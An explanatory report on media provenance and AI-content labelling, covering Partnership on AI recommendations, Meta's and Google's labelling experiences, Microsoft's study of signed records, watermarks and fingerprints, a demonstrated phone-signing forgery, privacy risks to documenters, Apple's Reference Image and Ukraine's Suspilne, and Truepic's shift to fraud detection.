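On 19 November 2024, the day it published Truepic's case, the Partnership on AI issued five policy recommendations that extended its advice beyond AI-generated media. Its *Towards Responsible AI Content* recommends that policymakers and companies define which uses of AI are important enough to disclose, support descriptive context for all media, standardise labels, fund user education, and back up labels with measures that stop harm at its source.

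PAI's case for giving context on all media starts from Meta's observation that AI will soon be part of most content people see online. If so, a label that only reports the use of AI will mean very little. Labelling only "material" uses, such as making someone appear to say something they never said, is difficult because no list of material edits can be complete. Colour correction, for example, is usually harmless, but not when someone uses it to change a politician's skin colour. PAI therefore wanted policies to support embedded information in all media by default, so that viewers, rather than a few companies, could judge which edits matter.

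Truepic made the same recommendation for a different reason. It wanted records on real photographs so that nobody could dismiss them as fake, whereas PAI was worried that the line between real and synthetic was getting harder to draw. The two arguments are compatible, but PAI's example was an AI-generated picture of a fire at a town hall, not a real picture that someone claims is fake.

There is little sign that Truepic caused the change. When PAI explains its recommendations, it discusses the cases from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn and the Stanford researchers, but not Truepic's. Months before Truepic joined, PAI had also used practice 16 to ask news organisations to work towards provenance for real media.

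On 17 June 2025 Partnership on AI (PAI) published seven themes drawn from the cases of all 18 supporters. The sixth is that all media should include context about where it came from. PAI now explicitly asks for provenance on "all content types, including authentic material", with prominent labels for high-risk content and subtle indicators for the rest. This is much closer to Truepic's position than practice 16 is, but it is only one of 30 recommendations in the document.

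### What Meta and Google learned from labels

In May 2024 Meta began labelling content "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that editing tools and image generators write into files. Photographers found the label on real pictures they had only retouched. On 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that this would still seem to punish Photoshop users more than people who generated whole images. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported that Meta announced another change in September so that the labels would better reflect how much AI a picture contained.

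The signals in these files were accurate, since the photographers had used AI tools, but Meta lost useful detail by reducing them to a three-word label. A label such as "taken with a camera, then retouched" would have avoided the problem, but it requires a record of both the real photograph and the AI edit.

In its case study for Partnership on AI, Google recommended prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm. But according to Partnership on AI, Google also warned that a yes-or-no AI label can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust. One reason is the implied authenticity effect, described in Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*. When some content carries an AI label, people may assume that everything without one is real.

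Suppose a feed shows 100 pictures, 60 real and 40 AI-generated, and the platform labels 30 of the 40. A viewer who takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity will be wrong about 10 of the 70 unlabelled pictures, and may trust those 10 more than before the platform had labels. Google responded by also giving people other information, such as a picture's source, its age and where else it appears. PAI's account of the research includes no measurements, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

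### Lost records and misread labels

In his 2024 testimony to the Senate subcommittee, Ibrahim conceded two common objections to signing. He said that without wide adoption, Content Credentials "can be easily lost" when a file moves to a platform that does not support them, and that people should not treat them as "stamps of blind trust".

He replied to the first objection that more browsers, platforms and device makers needed to adopt the standard. Adoption has grown since, but not enough. In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, Castellanos and Santos wrote in November 2026 that most content still carries no provenance data. Both work for WITNESS, which helped develop provenance tools and has no obvious reason to understate how widely they are used.

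In reply to the second, Ibrahim proposed education, which he called the most immediate area for government support. PAI also recommended education but acknowledged that it is underfunded. However, education has to counter misunderstandings that the labels themselves can create. YouTube tells viewers that some videos were "captured with a camera", which many people could easily take to mean that the events happened as shown.

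### Microsoft's study of combined methods

Microsoft, a founder of C2PA and Truepic's partner in Ukraine, has studied how far other methods can make up for the weaknesses of signed records. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) considers software that checks a file for a signed record, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's general look or sound, and it changes little after small edits.

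They assumed good conditions, in which the creator signs the file online in a secure data centre, and databases link its watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the record. They identified 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 gave high confidence that both the file and its record were unchanged. Those 20 all fall under the two situations at the top of this table.

| What the software finds | Confidence |
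|---|---|
| A signed record is attached, and its hash matches the file | High |
| The record is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored record, but the hash does not match | Low |
| Only the fingerprint matches | Lowest |
| Nothing matches | None |

Most files will end up in the last row until C2PA becomes more common. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the use of fingerprints to forensic investigators.

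This limits how much watermarks can help with lost records. When a platform shrinks a photograph, the watermark may survive and lead to the stored record, but the hash no longer matches and confidence drops to low. A platform that followed the recommendation would then show the viewer nothing. It could avoid this by signing a new record for the smaller photograph, which Young and colleagues suggest platforms explore.

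They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, and the new record would correctly show an AI edit. If a platform displays only "AI-modified", the real photograph looks fake. This attack deliberately reproduces Meta's labelling mistake, and it would suit anyone hoping to benefit from the liar's dividend. Young and colleagues propose showing viewers where the edit was made and a thumbnail of the original.

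Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods, even when combined. This is a serious limitation for photographs of a war, where a state is one of the parties with a motive to discredit the evidence.

### When a phone signs a false picture

Photographs from a phone or camera are harder to secure than images signed in a data centre, because the user has physical control of the device. Young and colleagues found that conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results without secure hardware. They were more hopeful about phones, because Android and iOS can report whether the signing software has been modified.

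Seven months later, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that someone who takes control of an Android phone can make it sign an AI-generated image as an unedited photograph. Buchanan demonstrated this with Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. Young and colleagues had recommended certificates that reflect how secure a device is, but a viewer who relied on the app's rating would have trusted Buchanan's forgery.

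Buchanan argues that the weakness affects C2PA camera apps on Android generally, and that manufacturers cannot realistically fix it in existing phones. He tested Google's app, and it is not known whether Truepic's camera software has the same weakness. His argument would apply to an Android app built with Truepic's software if the app relies on the same assurances from the phone. Truepic may also run its own checks that would catch some forgeries.

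The finding gives people who deny the damage a new argument, that the phone could have been compromised, though it doesn't suggest that anyone faked a photograph in Project Providence. If the photograph shows a damaged church, investigators can answer by visiting the site or comparing satellite images. A photograph of a passing military vehicle would be harder to defend, because the signature might be most of the evidence.

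### Risks to the person filming

WITNESS, one of the Framework's launch partners, has warned that signed records can expose the people who make them. Its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched on 8 July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which this could happen.

Masnick (2026) quotes one of them in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. When she tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file includes her name.

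Even if a photographer's name is left out, someone who collects months of their published work could combine the places, times and device identifiers to work out who took the pictures and where that person goes. WITNESS also points out that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work can carry credentials, without any change to the C2PA standard.

At the launch described in WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, WITNESS's Jacobo Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards against surveillance rather than an end to signing. C2PA already lets people remove some details, including location, but World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that they cannot remove every type of information and that removed details may still be accessible in some cases.

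Removing the location would also make photographs of war damage in Ukraine less useful, because much of their value comes from showing when and where they were taken. Those details are also the most likely to endanger a documenter near the front line. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record in a restricted archive for investigators and publish a copy without the location.

People who leave out a record for their own safety would suffer most if viewers came to distrust unsigned footage. If 5 of the 60 real pictures in the feed of 100 carried a signed record from a camera, the unsigned pictures would include 55 real ones and 40 AI-generated ones. A viewer who dismissed everything unsigned would then reject more real pictures than fakes. Young and colleagues give citizens' footage of atrocities as a case where people might need other evidence. In response, they propose better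 display, media literacy and wider access to secure devices, including where internet access is unreliable. This distrust is only a prediction so far, and the effect may be small while so few real pictures carry a record.

### Apple and Ukraine's public broadcaster

Young and colleagues predicted in January 2026 that attention would shift from identifying AI-generated media back to proving what is real. In September, Apple announced a feature for this purpose, Apple Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Gregory also works for WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

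1. In the factory, each camera sensor generates its own signing key, and the private half never leaves the sensor.
2. When the user chooses Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw picture and the earliest time at which the user could have taken it. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and a second timestamp soon sets the latest possible time.
3. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative". If the user chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the finished image.

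The sensor signs the picture before any other part of the phone handles it, so controlling the phone's software should not be enough to carry out the kind of forgery Buchanan demonstrated. Every finished image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer. Apple doesn't rely on location to verify the image, and it can revoke all images from a sensor that appears to be compromised.

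A forger could still photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen. Apple runs a fraud check on the raw data, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the check covers this. Viewers also have to trust Apple, which runs the servers and does not disclose how its fraud check works.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, began signing its own photographs in 2026 in a beta rollout of C2PA, and it plans to add audio and video. Readers can open a "cr" mark on its website to see who published an image and what changes were made. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that sign pictures as the photographer takes them, and SSL.com supplied the certificates for free.

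Two cameras is a very small start for a national broadcaster. But the project has much the same aim as Project Providence, and a newsroom can now do this work without Truepic. A signature's value depends on how far people trust the signer, so Suspilne has an advantage over individual documenters because its audience already knows who it is.

### The Framework and Truepic in 2026

EU law now requires providers of generative AI to make the indirect disclosure that the Framework's practice 6 recommends for builders. The AI Act's transparency rules came into force at the beginning of August 2026, according to Mondaq's *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*. Providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them, as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever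 is higher.

That EU duty applies to synthetic media, so the Framework still goes further on consent and on provenance for real recordings. California is starting to regulate provenance for real recordings. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that its law will require large platforms to keep and display provenance data, where technically feasible, from January 2027. Makers of new cameras and phones will have to let users add it from 2028. The state was still amending the law at the time.

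It is unclear whether PAI has updated the Framework in response to any of this. When it published cases from Google, Meedan and Code for Africa, it promised to incorporate the lessons into the Framework "in the coming months", but it published the seven themes as a separate document. PAI stopped collecting cases in that format after that round, and Truepic does not appear to have submitted a second case.

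Truepic now presents itself mainly as a company that helps businesses detect fraud. In January 2026 it called its field "Visual Risk Intelligence" and reported growing use of its technology against retail, recall and warranty fraud (Truepic, 2026). Its main product, Truepic Vision, authenticates images and data for companies and includes a network for sharing alerts about suspicious activity across the financial sector. The change is partly one of emphasis, since Ibrahim had already told the Senate in 2024 that Truepic's customers included insurers and credit bureaus.

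Signing photographs works better in insurance than on social media. An insurer can tell a customer which app to use, receive the photographs directly and check the records itself. This means no platform can strip the records, and the public does not have to interpret a label. If a picture of a damaged roof looks suspicious, the insurer can ask for another or send someone to look.
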